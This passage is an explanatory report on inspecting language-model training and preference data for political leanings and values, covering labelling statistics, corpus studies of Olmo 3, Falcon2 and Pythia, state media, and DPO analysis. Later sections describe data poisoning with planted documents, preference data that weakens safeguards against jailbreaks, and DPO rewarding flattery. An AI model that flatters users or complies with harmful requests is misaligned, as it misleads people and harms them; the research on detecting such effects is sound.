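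The choice of value scheme matters because a value can be prominent in one scheme and absent from another. A column urging readers to keep a steady salary clearly expresses security in Schwartz's scheme, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the five moral foundations. A corpus full of such columns could look balanced to an inspector who used only the foundations.

Researchers can also derive categories from the text. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used a language model to extract values from the reasons that people and models gave for their moral judgements, grouped similar expressions by computer, and used another model to name the groups. This produced 60 values. The method can find values that nobody thought to look for. But the categories depend on the texts, so an inspector who wants to compare two corpora has to build one set of categories from both.

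Researchers usually measure political views either on a single left–right scale or issue by issue. A single scale is simple, but it hides the position of someone who wants both higher welfare spending and less immigration.

### Mentioning a view and endorsing it

An inspector who counted every match for "quit your job" as support for leaving secure work would be wrong about three of these four invented passages:

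| Passage | Contains the phrase | Writer's view of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| "Quit your job before you start to hate it." | Yes | For |
| "People who tell you to quit your job have never missed a rent payment." | Yes | Against |
| "Can I claim benefits if I'm told to quit your job scheme?" | Yes | None |
| "My father called me a fool when I left the bank. He now does the accounts for my bakery." | No | For |

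Dictionary methods, which count words associated with each moral foundation, have the same weakness. For example, if a whistleblower writes that "loyalty" was the company's word for silence, the method still adds one to the count for loyalty. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) describes these methods as widely used but lower in precision than language models, meaning that a smaller share of the items they label deserve the label.

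A language model can still misclassify a text that quotes a view in order to condemn it. Suppose 1,000 pages quote a slogan against a minority, 900 to condemn it and 100 to support it. A model that classifies 90 percent of each group correctly will label 180 pages as supportive, but half of those condemn the slogan. At the same accuracy, this share of errors grows as a larger proportion of the pages quoting a view condemn it.

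A better labelling method is to check whether a text discusses an issue before judging which side it takes. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used a method of this kind in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They instructed a model to label a text as supporting or opposing a policy only if its position was explicit or unambiguously implied, and as neutral if it discussed the policy without a clear position.

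The inspector also has to decide whose view to record. A novel may include a persuasive speech by a character the author plainly dislikes, and a news report may quote a minister at length without agreeing. To forecast what a model will learn, it seems sensible to record the view, the speaker and the writer's attitude separately, because text that condemns a view can still teach a model how to express it. For example, a model trained on a page that refutes propaganda learns to continue the propaganda as well as the refutation.

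### Checking the labels

Two readers who label the same passages will sometimes agree by chance, especially when most passages belong in one category. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each decide that 20 of 100 passages favour secure jobs, and they give the same label to 90 passages. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68 percent, of the passages. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

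The rule for settling disagreements between readers can change the estimated share even more. Suppose three readers look for appeals to authority in 100 passages. All three find one in 5 passages, exactly two find one in another 10, and only a single reader finds one in another 25. A majority rule gives 15 percent, while counting every passage that at least one reader labelled gives 40 percent. Researchers use both rules. *Beyond Human Judgment* criticises strict majority voting for discarding subtle moral content and keeping the easier cases.

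Classifiers trained on one kind of writing tend to do worse on others. A classifier trained on political posts may have learned the vocabulary of online arguments, which is little help with sermons or recipes. An inspector therefore needs to test the classifier on passages from the corpus being inspected, including many ordinary ones that express no relevant view.

Those ordinary passages matter most when a view is rare. Suppose 0.1 percent of documents express a view. A classifier detects 95 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of the others (its specificity). In a million documents:

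- 1,000 express the view, and the classifier flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 do not, and the classifier flags 9,990 of them by mistake.

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged documents, or about 9 percent, express the view. An inspector who used the flagged share as the view's share of the corpus would report 1.1 percent, about eleven times the true figure.

The inspector can correct for known error rates:

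true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 0.1 percent. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the real rate were 0.9 percent instead of the assumed 1 percent, the estimate would be slightly below zero.

Checking the flagged documents again is usually better. A second classifier with the same accuracy would keep about 903 of the 950 true hits and only 100 of the documents flagged by mistake, if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In practice, both will probably misclassify the same sarcastic documents, so people should read a sample of what remains.

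### Political content in open training data

Ceron and colleagues applied these methods to the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three open model families. They chose families whose training datasets do not overlap, so that a shared dataset could not explain any common leaning.

They drew most of their samples by reservoir sampling, which takes one pass through a corpus. The program keeps the first *N* documents. Each later document, number *i* in the corpus, replaces a random kept document with probability *N*/*i*. This gives every document the same chance of selection. They excluded subsets of code and mathematics and removed non-English text, so their percentages describe only the rest of each dataset.

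Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document received the other model's label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it received Gemma's label. The neutral label covers both centrist documents and those with no political content.

| Dataset | Documents | Left | Right | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
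|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3 pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3 midtraining) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2 pretraining) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct SFT | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct DPO | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

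Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. Post-training data had less political content than pretraining data but a much larger imbalance. These figures count documents, so a slogan and a long manifesto have equal weight, although a model trains on far more tokens from the manifesto.

The samples are large enough that sampling error is small. For the left-leaning share of Dolma 3, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.05 percentage points. Classifier errors are a bigger concern. On articles from popular American news sites, the classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. If missing articles in this way were its only kind of error, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text in Dolma 3 would be about 2.3 instead of 1.77.

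False positives are harder to assess. The classifier did better on a second test, which used 145 documents from the training data, but all of them leaned left or right, so the test could not measure how often the classifier labels a neutral page as political. If the classifier labelled 1 percent of neutral pages in Dolma 3 as left-leaning, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning share.

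Ceron and colleagues also looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of the documents they could match in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb. This offers less confirmation than it appears to, because 79 percent of the outlets on their list were left-leaning (74, against 20 right-leaning) and they counted only documents that the classifier had already labelled as political.

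In Dolma 3, left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared 16 of their 20 most common topics, including the federal government, climate and China. But across the datasets, left-leaning documents gave more attention to minority rights, gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones emphasised taxation, markets, Christianity, gun laws and the law on abortion. A model could therefore learn a political leaning partly from which problems people discuss, even where the text takes no explicit side on a policy.

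### From documents to model answers

To compare the data with the models, the researchers measured both on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini labelled whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and a dataset's stance was:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

A score of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. The paper's counts for RefinedWeb give these scores:

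| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
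| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

Two people labelled 200 documents to test this step. Their kappa averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.48 on financial policy to 0.89 on the environment, so the scores are more reliable for some issues than for others.

The models responded to 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for three free days of childcare a week. Each statement appeared in six wordings, including a negated one, and with twelve different instructions. The researchers sampled 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 per statement. A model scored near 1 on an issue if it consistently agreed, near −1 if it consistently disagreed, and near 0 if its answer changed with the wording.

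They then calculated the Pearson correlation, *r*, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It was 0.92 between Dolma 3 and the Olmo 3 base model, and 0.96 between the SFT data and the model after SFT. It was 0.88 for Falcon2 and RefinedWeb, but only 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, with a confidence interval that included zero, mainly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. The average was 0.88.

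The base Olmo model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining establishes the match between data and model. That is plausible, but the base model learned from more than ordinary web pages, because its midtraining data contains assistant-style dialogue.

### Why the correlation does not show a cause

With only eight issues, the correlation depends heavily on how the researchers defined them. Support counts as left-leaning for four of the issues and right-leaning for the other four. Two left-leaning sources will therefore tend to score positively on the first four and negatively on the rest, which by itself produces a high correlation.

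A hypothetical model that always took the left-leaning side with the same strength would score 0.5 on four issues and −0.5 on the others. Its scores would correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon2's did, even though the strength of its leaning wouldn't vary with the data. The observed correlations are therefore good evidence that both models and data lean left on these issues, but weaker evidence that a model leans furthest left on the issues where its data does.

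The corpora also resemble one another too closely to separate their effects. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average. If *a*, *b* and *c* are three sets of scores, the correlation between *a* and *c* must be at least:

*r*(*a*, *b*) × *r*(*b*, *c*) − √[(1 − *r*(*a*, *b*)²) × (1 − *r*(*b*, *c*)²)]

The Olmo 3 base model correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.956. Olmo 3 must therefore correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.76 or higher, although RefinedWeb was not one of its training datasets. A model could correlate just as strongly with data it never saw.

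The political documents and the model's answers could also have a common cause. For example, a model might favour free childcare because many parenting forums and medical pages treat looking after children as important. Most of those pages would be labelled neutral, so the model might give much the same answer even if a developer removed the 6 percent of Dolma 3 labelled as political. The labelling model may also contribute to the match between the documents and the answers, since it could interpret ambiguous documents in line with leanings it shares with the models under study.

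Ceron and colleagues state that their results are associative and do not show that changing the data would change a model's stances proportionally. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between models and training data on issues from 32 US Supreme Court cases. This finding makes the association more credible, but directly testing how the data affects a model's stances requires changing the data.

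### State media

Researchers can also compare models' answers across languages, because some governments control the press more than others. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Languages differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this result correlational. They also found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English.

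Their other evidence is stronger. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training corpora, and when they trained a model further on such text, the model became more favourable to the Chinese government. The text can therefore have the suspected effect, but it is harder to say how much of a commercial model's leaning comes from it, because the developers' full training data is unavailable.

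*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) measured how much of the FineWeb corpora comes from state media by matching web addresses against those of known state outlets. These ranged from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. The share was large in several languages with little text online. State outlets supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages, and in both languages more than half of those pages came from government-controlled outlets.

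In English, the share of state-media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. As a share of all English pages, controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent. The sharp change after 2024 came mainly from independent outlets that blocked web crawlers. These figures use the 2025 classifications for every year, which count Voice of America as controlled throughout. With the 2022 classifications, the controlled share of state-media pages rose from 33 to 82 percent.

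Counting pages by source avoids having to tell whether a text endorses a view or only mentions it, but it counts a state broadcaster's football results as state media and misses a government statement copied onto a private news site. By this method, state outlets supplied only 0.2 percent of Chinese pages, which could understate how much state-approved wording the corpus contains.

Even a perfect count of the opinions in a corpus might not describe what people think. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, argues that Russian-language pages on subjects such as LGBT rights disproportionately reflect the state's position because Russian law suppresses other views. The developers therefore filtered Russian text by topic. The filter may well have made the corpus more representative of private opinion, but nobody can confirm that by counting published pages, which leave out views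 people weren't free to publish.

### Culture and morality

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's answers about culture to particular words in its pretraining corpus. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examines what OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model gave more answers containing memorised items specific to a culture when that culture appeared often in the pretraining data, and it gave no such answers for some rare cultures. It also tended to name items that were extremely common in the corpus, whichever culture the prompt mentioned.

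However, models do not always perform better on entities that appear more often. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) examines why models favour Western names and things more strongly in Arabic than in English. Models answered questions best about entities that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times, and did worse on both rarer and more common ones, possibly because many Arabic names are also ordinary words, so a high count may mix several meanings. The counts came from mC4, a public web corpus, because the models' own training data was not public.

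The evidence on moral values is less direct. According to *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), most models favor care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more strongly than people do. Among models from the same company, the larger and more capable ones were further from the human results. If a company trains its small and large models on similar text, the proportions of values in that text cannot explain the difference between them.

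*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that corpora dominated by English can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. This bias may persist when the models work in other languages. So even if an inspector finds a balance of views in the Arabic part of a corpus, the model's answers in Arabic may not reflect it.

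### Frequency and internal representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for effects of frequency inside a model. They studied factual pairs, such as a musician and an instrument or a country and its capital. For each type of pair, they tested whether one simple formula could turn the model's activation for the first item, *s*, into its activation for the answer, *o*:

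*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

*W* is a grid of numbers and *b* is a list of numbers, both estimated from eight examples. If the formula captures how the model connects musicians with instruments, researchers can use it to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

The causality score correlated more strongly with how often the two items in a pair appeared together in the training data (0.82) than with how often each item appeared separately (0.66 and 0.59). Average scores exceeded 0.9 once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in pretraining.

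Merullo and colleagues also reversed the method, which could help when a developer releases a model but withholds its corpus. They used measurements from OLMo to build a tool that estimates word counts, then applied it to GPT-J. For the second item in each pair, 65 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42 percent using only the model's output probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates could still be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in the corpus, but the tool estimated 5,826 from the question about Prince William's mother and 131 from the one about Prince Harry's.

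These results concern facts, and the researchers deliberately left out looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men. Values are harder to count than facts because "leaving a secure job" appears with "reckless" both in warnings and in essays that reject those warnings. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites work that could identify moral foundations from activations with a similarly simple formula. A comparable experiment on values might therefore be possible, but it would need to count endorsement and condemnation separately.

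### Views too rare for a random sample

Random sampling works well for estimating a common leaning and badly for finding a small batch of unusual documents. Suppose someone hides 250 documents among 100 million. The chance of missing all of them in a random sample of *n* documents is roughly:

(1 − 250 / 100,000,000)ⁿ

A sample needs about 1.2 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the hidden documents. It would contain three of them on average, and a classifier with 99 percent specificity would mistakenly flag about 12,000 of the others.

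If 250 documents were hidden among the 3.87 billion in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, an inspector would need to sample about 46 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A sample as large as the one Ceron and colleagues took from Dolma 3 would have only about a 3 percent chance. Their study aimed to measure broad leanings, and a sample can measure those well but still miss a small batch of hidden documents.

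Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a few hundred planted documents can affect a large model's behaviour. Those documents were designed to have an effect, and a few hundred ordinary essays in favour of secure jobs would probably do much less. Still, an inspector cannot dismiss a group of documents just because it makes up 0.00025 percent of the corpus. Searching for repeated phrases, sudden spikes in similar pages or unusual sources is more likely to find such a group than drawing a larger random sample, if the documents share a feature the inspector thinks to look for.

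## Inspecting fine-tuning and preference data

Hidden batches are easier to find in post-training data because the datasets are far smaller. In Dolci, the Allen Institute's post-training data for Olmo 3, the preference set for the Instruct version, which answers without writing out its reasoning first, contains 259,922 pairs of responses. If 250 of those pairs were unusual, an inspector who read about 3,100 at random would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. To have the same chance of seeing one of 250 unusual documents in the pretraining mix, the inspector would have to read 46 million documents.

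One person spending a minute on each pair would need a little over two years of full-time work to read the whole set. A language model could read it for about $39, assuming 1,500 tokens per pair and the earlier price of $0.10 per million tokens. At that cost, an inspector can afford to revise the labelling instructions and relabel the whole set many times.

These sets can also have a large effect on behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, altered about 5 percent of Dolci's SFT examples and preference pairs so that the explanations in the responses mentioned goblins. A model trained on the altered data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions. The altered data included 87,000 SFT responses and 13,680 pairs, so this result doesn't show that a handful of altered examples would have the same effect.

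### Reading both responses in a pair

An SFT example is fairly simple to interpret, since training makes its response more likely. A preference pair is harder, because DPO trains the model on the contrast between two responses. For each pair, it tries to increase this margin:

margin = ln(*p*⁺ / *p*₀⁺) − ln(*p*⁻ / *p*₀⁻)

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses during training, and *p*₀⁺ and *p*₀⁻ are the probabilities it gave them before DPO. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.39.

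The margin is also 1.39 if the preferred response stays as likely as before and the rejected one becomes a quarter as likely. A model can therefore learn to avoid something in the rejected response without becoming much more like the preferred one. Someone who reads only the preferred responses could easily misjudge what the model learns from the pairs. For instance, if both responses recommend the secure job, the model may learn a lot about tone from the pair but nothing about jobs.

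### Labelling with a list of values

The simplest method is to label each item with a value from a fixed list. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for "human value", assigned a value to each paper they kept, and grouped similar values into a list of seven. Five annotators then labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset.

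| Value | Share of items | A conversation with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | Someone asks where to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | Someone asks which branch of the military has the most personnel |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | Someone wants to rob their dentist, and the assistant advises against it |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | The assistant declines to compare Latinos to animals |
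| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | Someone with anxiety wants to feel more comfortable around people |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | Someone asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | Someone asks why they can't hit their own dog |

The five annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 on the 200 items they all labelled. (This measure corrects for chance, like kappa, and works with more than two annotators.) Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and on two other datasets, WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, 84 percent were right.

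Justice and rights appeared least often in all three datasets, making up 1.76 percent of HH-RLHF, 0.17 percent of Alpaca GPT-4 and 0.04 percent of WebGPT Comparisons (about 8 of 19,578 items). Obi and colleagues argue that so few examples cannot cover the range of situations in which justice matters, and that models trained on them may handle such situations badly. That could be true, but models are also trained on a great deal of text about justice during pretraining.

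A more basic problem is that the labels mostly describe what the person wanted. A question about the size of the army and navy expresses no value under Huang and colleagues' definition, because it involves no normative consideration. The high share for information seeking mainly shows that people ask assistants for information. The labels also don't record which side the assistant took. In one conversation labelled "civility and tolerance", someone asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred response goes along with the idea. Obi and colleagues noticed this by reading the conversation.

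The results are also of very little use for predicting what a model would learn from DPO. In HH-RLHF, wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84 percent of the preferred versions and 33.71 percent of the rejected ones, while justice and rights accounted for 1.76 percent of both. This isn't surprising, since both responses answer the same person. The classifier may also have missed differences, because it processed at most 128 tokens of each item. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical up to the final response, so in a long conversation the classifier would have processed the same text twice. For WebGPT Comparisons, the researchers classified only the first of the two answers, regardless of which one raters had preferred.

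### Learning the categories from the data

A value list would be more useful if the inspector used it to compare two responses, asking which shows more concern for justice or more caution about money. But this would still miss any difference the inspector didn't think to list.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues instead learn readable descriptions of preference data from the data itself. A description might be "gives a firm recommendation", and an inspector can then count how often raters preferred the response that fits it.

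Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, exactly one response gives a firm recommendation, and raters preferred that response in 650 of them. Raters seem to like firmness, though the firm responses may also be longer. If raters preferred the firm response in only 204, or 51 percent, of the 400 pairs whose responses are similar in length, then length probably explains most of the overall preference.

This matters if the inspector wants to know what the raters valued. It matters less for predicting what the model will learn, because firmness and length go together in the data and the model could pick up either or both. A description that misrepresents the raters can still predict the model's behaviour. The only way to find out whether it does is to train on the pairs. Bhalla and colleagues did this in a full post-training run, which they say distinguishes their work from earlier studies of this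 kind.

### Features that separate preferred from rejected responses

The method uses a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in a model's activations. This small network is trained to express the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. A feature may be active mainly on text with a recognisable subject, such as scripture, or style, such as polite refusal. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. The autoencoder had about 65,000 features, of which around 128 were active on a typical token.

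Bhalla and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's SFT data. One version of their procedure works like this:

1. Group features that tend to be active on the same texts. This produced 814 clusters.
2. Group the preference pairs by the features that appear in either response, ignoring which response was preferred. This produced 512 groups, with a median of 401 pairs.
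3. For each pair, give a feature +1 if it is active on more than 1 percent of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. Average these numbers over a cluster to get its score for the pair.
4. For each combination of a cluster and a group, compare the average score inside the group with the average outside it.
5. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, and keep only combinations where the difference has the same sign in both.

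The researchers did not use the preference labels in the second step. If they had grouped pairs by how the preferred response differed from the rejected one, every group would have contained a consistent difference by construction, and the test would only have recovered that difference.

The comparison in step four uses a two-sample statistic:

*z* = (mean inside − mean outside) / √(*s*²ᵢₙ / *n*ᵢₙ + *s*²ₒᵤₜ / *n*ₒᵤₜ)

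Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of pairs. Suppose 400 pairs concern career choices, and the average score for a cluster of features about financial warnings is 0.20 in those pairs and 0.05 in the other 246,449. If both standard deviations are 0.5, *z* is about 0.15 / 0.025, or 6, which would be very unlikely by chance. The hypothesis would be that DPO teaches the model to warn people about money when they ask about careers. It is better to compare with the other pairs than with zero, because preferred responses may be longer throughout the dataset, and longer responses tend to contain more of every feature.

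However, 814 clusters and 512 groups make about 417,000 combinations. If none of them reflected a real difference, about 21,000 would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance, and about half would have the same sign in both halves of the data. The researchers reduce this problem by ranking each combination by the smaller of its two half-sample effects. Someone still has to read the pairs behind a result before taking it seriously. The researchers built a viewer for this, with cluster descriptions written by a language model.

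Another version starts from the prompts and groups the preference pairs by prompt type. This can show whether a general increase in refusals means that the data rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing harmless requests for advice.

### How well the hypotheses predicted training

Bhalla and colleagues tested the forecasts by training the model on the Dolci pairs and comparing its responses before and after DPO. The forecasts based on response features explained about 90 percent of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9), while those based on prompts explained about 58 percent (R² = 0.58). The researchers expected the prompt-based forecasts to be less accurate because a type of prompt often makes up only about 0.1 percent of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

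An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made before training, but the test was fairly favourable. The prompts came from Dolci, and the researchers measured changes with the same features they used for the predictions. The autoencoder also captured only 83 percent of the variation in activations on this dataset, so a difference in the remaining 17 percent would not show up in either the forecast or the check.

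Using the viewer, they found that Dolci contains pairs in which the preferred response complies with an unsafe request, so they predicted that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards. They tested this with standard sets of harmful requests, including "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round safeguards). In the table, a higher safety score is better.

| Model trained on Dolci | Safety score, before and after DPO | Harmful responses, before and after | Compliance with harmless requests, before and after |
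|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.849, 0.758 | 15.7%, 21.7% | 88.8%, 98.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.874, 0.830 | 12.0%, 13.2% | 89.6%, 98.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.904, 0.815 | 9.0%, 14.3% | 90.0%, 100% |

Llama's rate of harmful responses rose by 6 percentage points, a relative increase of more than a third. The smaller Olmo model's rate rose by only 1.2 points. All three models also became more willing to answer harmless requests and more accurate on tests of reasoning and knowledge, so a developer who looked only at helpfulness would have judged the training a clear success. The pairs seem to have taught a general willingness to answer. Dolci isn't the only preference set with this effect. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on an older set, Tulu 3, its rate of harmful responses rose from 7.4 to 19.7 percent.

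Some evidence suggests that particular pairs were responsible. The researchers ranked the pairs by how much more the rejected response resembled a refusal than the preferred one did, dropped the top 5 percent and trained again. Llama then gave harmful responses 15.6 percent of the time, almost exactly its rate before DPO.

### When a correct forecast points to the wrong pairs

The version that starts from prompts led to four narrower predictions, and all four predicted behaviours increased after DPO. For three of these behaviours, the researchers also removed suspect pairs from the data and repeated the training. Each test used 100 prompts.

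| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without the suspect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from a description of it | 8% | 25% | 28% |
| Tropes from a genre of crude fan fiction (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Invented web links in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for people who ask about physics (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | Not tested |

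Bhalla and colleagues picked these as some of the most striking results, so four successes out of four is not a fair estimate of how often such hypotheses are right. The last column is more informative. For benchmarks and fan fiction, removing the pairs that had prompted the forecast brought no improvement. For links, the researchers removed 9,732 pairs (3.75 percent of the dataset), and the model still invented almost ten times as many links as before DPO.

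The forecast was therefore correct in each case, but the suspect pairs were not necessary for the change. For fan fiction, the researchers later found a much larger batch of similar material in the SFT data. They suspect that SFT had already taught the behaviour and that other, related pairs then strengthened it. Someone inspecting only the preference data would have found a plausible cause but missed the bigger one in the SFT data.

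The physics pairs also show how a better answer can have an unwanted trait. In one pair, someone complains that no explanation really defines what a photon is. The preferred response opens by telling them they are absolutely right to be frustrated, then promises a clear definition. The rejected response gives a definition, then spends much of the rest praising its own accuracy. The preferred response looks better for reasons unrelated to flattery, but it is also more flattering. If this happens in enough pairs, DPO will reward flattery even though nobody intended it to.

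However, the effect was narrow. The model already scored high on a broader set of tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) before DPO, and its scores changed only slightly afterward. The researchers found little clearly sycophantic data outside the physics pairs.

### Following values through Olmo 3's training

Another group of researchers studied how a whole set of values changes, rather than a single behaviour such as refusal or flattery, by testing Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each stage of its training. Each of their 43,960 questions gives the model an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265. The list condenses the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues found in Claude's conversations.

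In an invented example, someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, which sets financial prudence against loyalty. Each real question comes with 14 model-written responses, seven for each value, which mark the points on a scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. A language model compares Olmo's answer with these responses and places it on both scales. If the answer gets 5 for prudence and 2 for loyalty, the comparison counts as a win for prudence.

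The researchers turned the contests into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which people also use to rank chess players. It gives each value a score *s* such that:

P(value *a* beats value *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*sₐ* − *s_b*))

A value that scores 1 point higher than another should beat it about 73 percent of the time. The 265 values form 34,980 pairs, so the test has only one or two questions for most pairs. But each value appears in about 330 questions, and the model can use indirect evidence. If prudence usually beats loyalty, and loyalty usually beats adventure, prudence should rank above adventure even if no question compares the two.

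The ranking changed most during the Instruct model's own SFT and during DPO. An earlier round of SFT on written-out reasoning changed it less, and reinforcement learning changed it least. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because it rewarded answers that can be checked and included no further training on preferences.

The base model ranked safety-related values low, as one would expect from a model that simply continues the text it receives. SFT, which included explicit safety data, raised the ranking of values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age and developmental appropriateness". DPO then lowered them again, while values such as "goal orientation", "luxury" and "sexual freedom and pleasure" rose, and the finished model gave safety little priority.

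A ranking shows only relative positions, so a value can fall because others have risen. Measurements by Bhalla and colleagues support the ranking result, since they show that DPO on the same data increased Olmo 3 7B's rate of harmful responses by 1.2 points. However, the drop in the safety values might suggest a bigger change in behavior than this small increase.

### How much of the change was refusal

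Many of these values are hard to separate from a willingness to refuse. If someone asks for a pirated textbook, for example, the response that most favours intellectual property rights is a refusal. For each value, the researchers took the model-written responses that most favoured it and calculated the share that were refusals. They then compared these refusal scores with the value rankings of 12 leading commercial models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of what looks like a detailed profile of a model's values may therefore come from how readily it refuses.

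The researchers then wrote a new test with questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer and model responses that never refuse. Changes in the rankings were still related to the old refusal scores, but less strongly. A model that becomes more careful about one kind of risk probably becomes more careful about others, even in conversations where refusing is not an option. This fits the persona hypothesis, but it also means the 265 values contain far fewer than 265 independent pieces of information. When the researchers analysed how models represent the values internally, two directions accounted for much of the variation, one separating safe values from unsafe ones and the other separating emotion from logic.

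### Forecasting value changes from activations

The same researchers tried to predict the new ranking using only the model from before a training stage and the data for that stage. For DPO, they recorded the model's activations on both responses in each pair and subtracted one from the other. They also calculated a direction in the activations for each value, using the model-written responses from the test. The forecast for value *v* is the average projection of the differences onto that direction:

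predicted change in *v* = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻) · *d_v*

Here *h*ᵢ⁺ and *h*ᵢ⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected responses in pair *i*, *N* is the number of pairs, *d_v* is the direction for the value, and the dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. For SFT, the dataset's response replaces the preferred one, and the model's natural response replaces the rejected one.

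A small example with two activation numbers shows how this works. Suppose three pairs have differences of (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0), which average to (2, 0). If the direction for security is (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for adventure is (0.6, −0.8), the projections are:

- security: 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 1.6
- adventure: 2 × 0.6 + 0 × (−0.8) = 1.2

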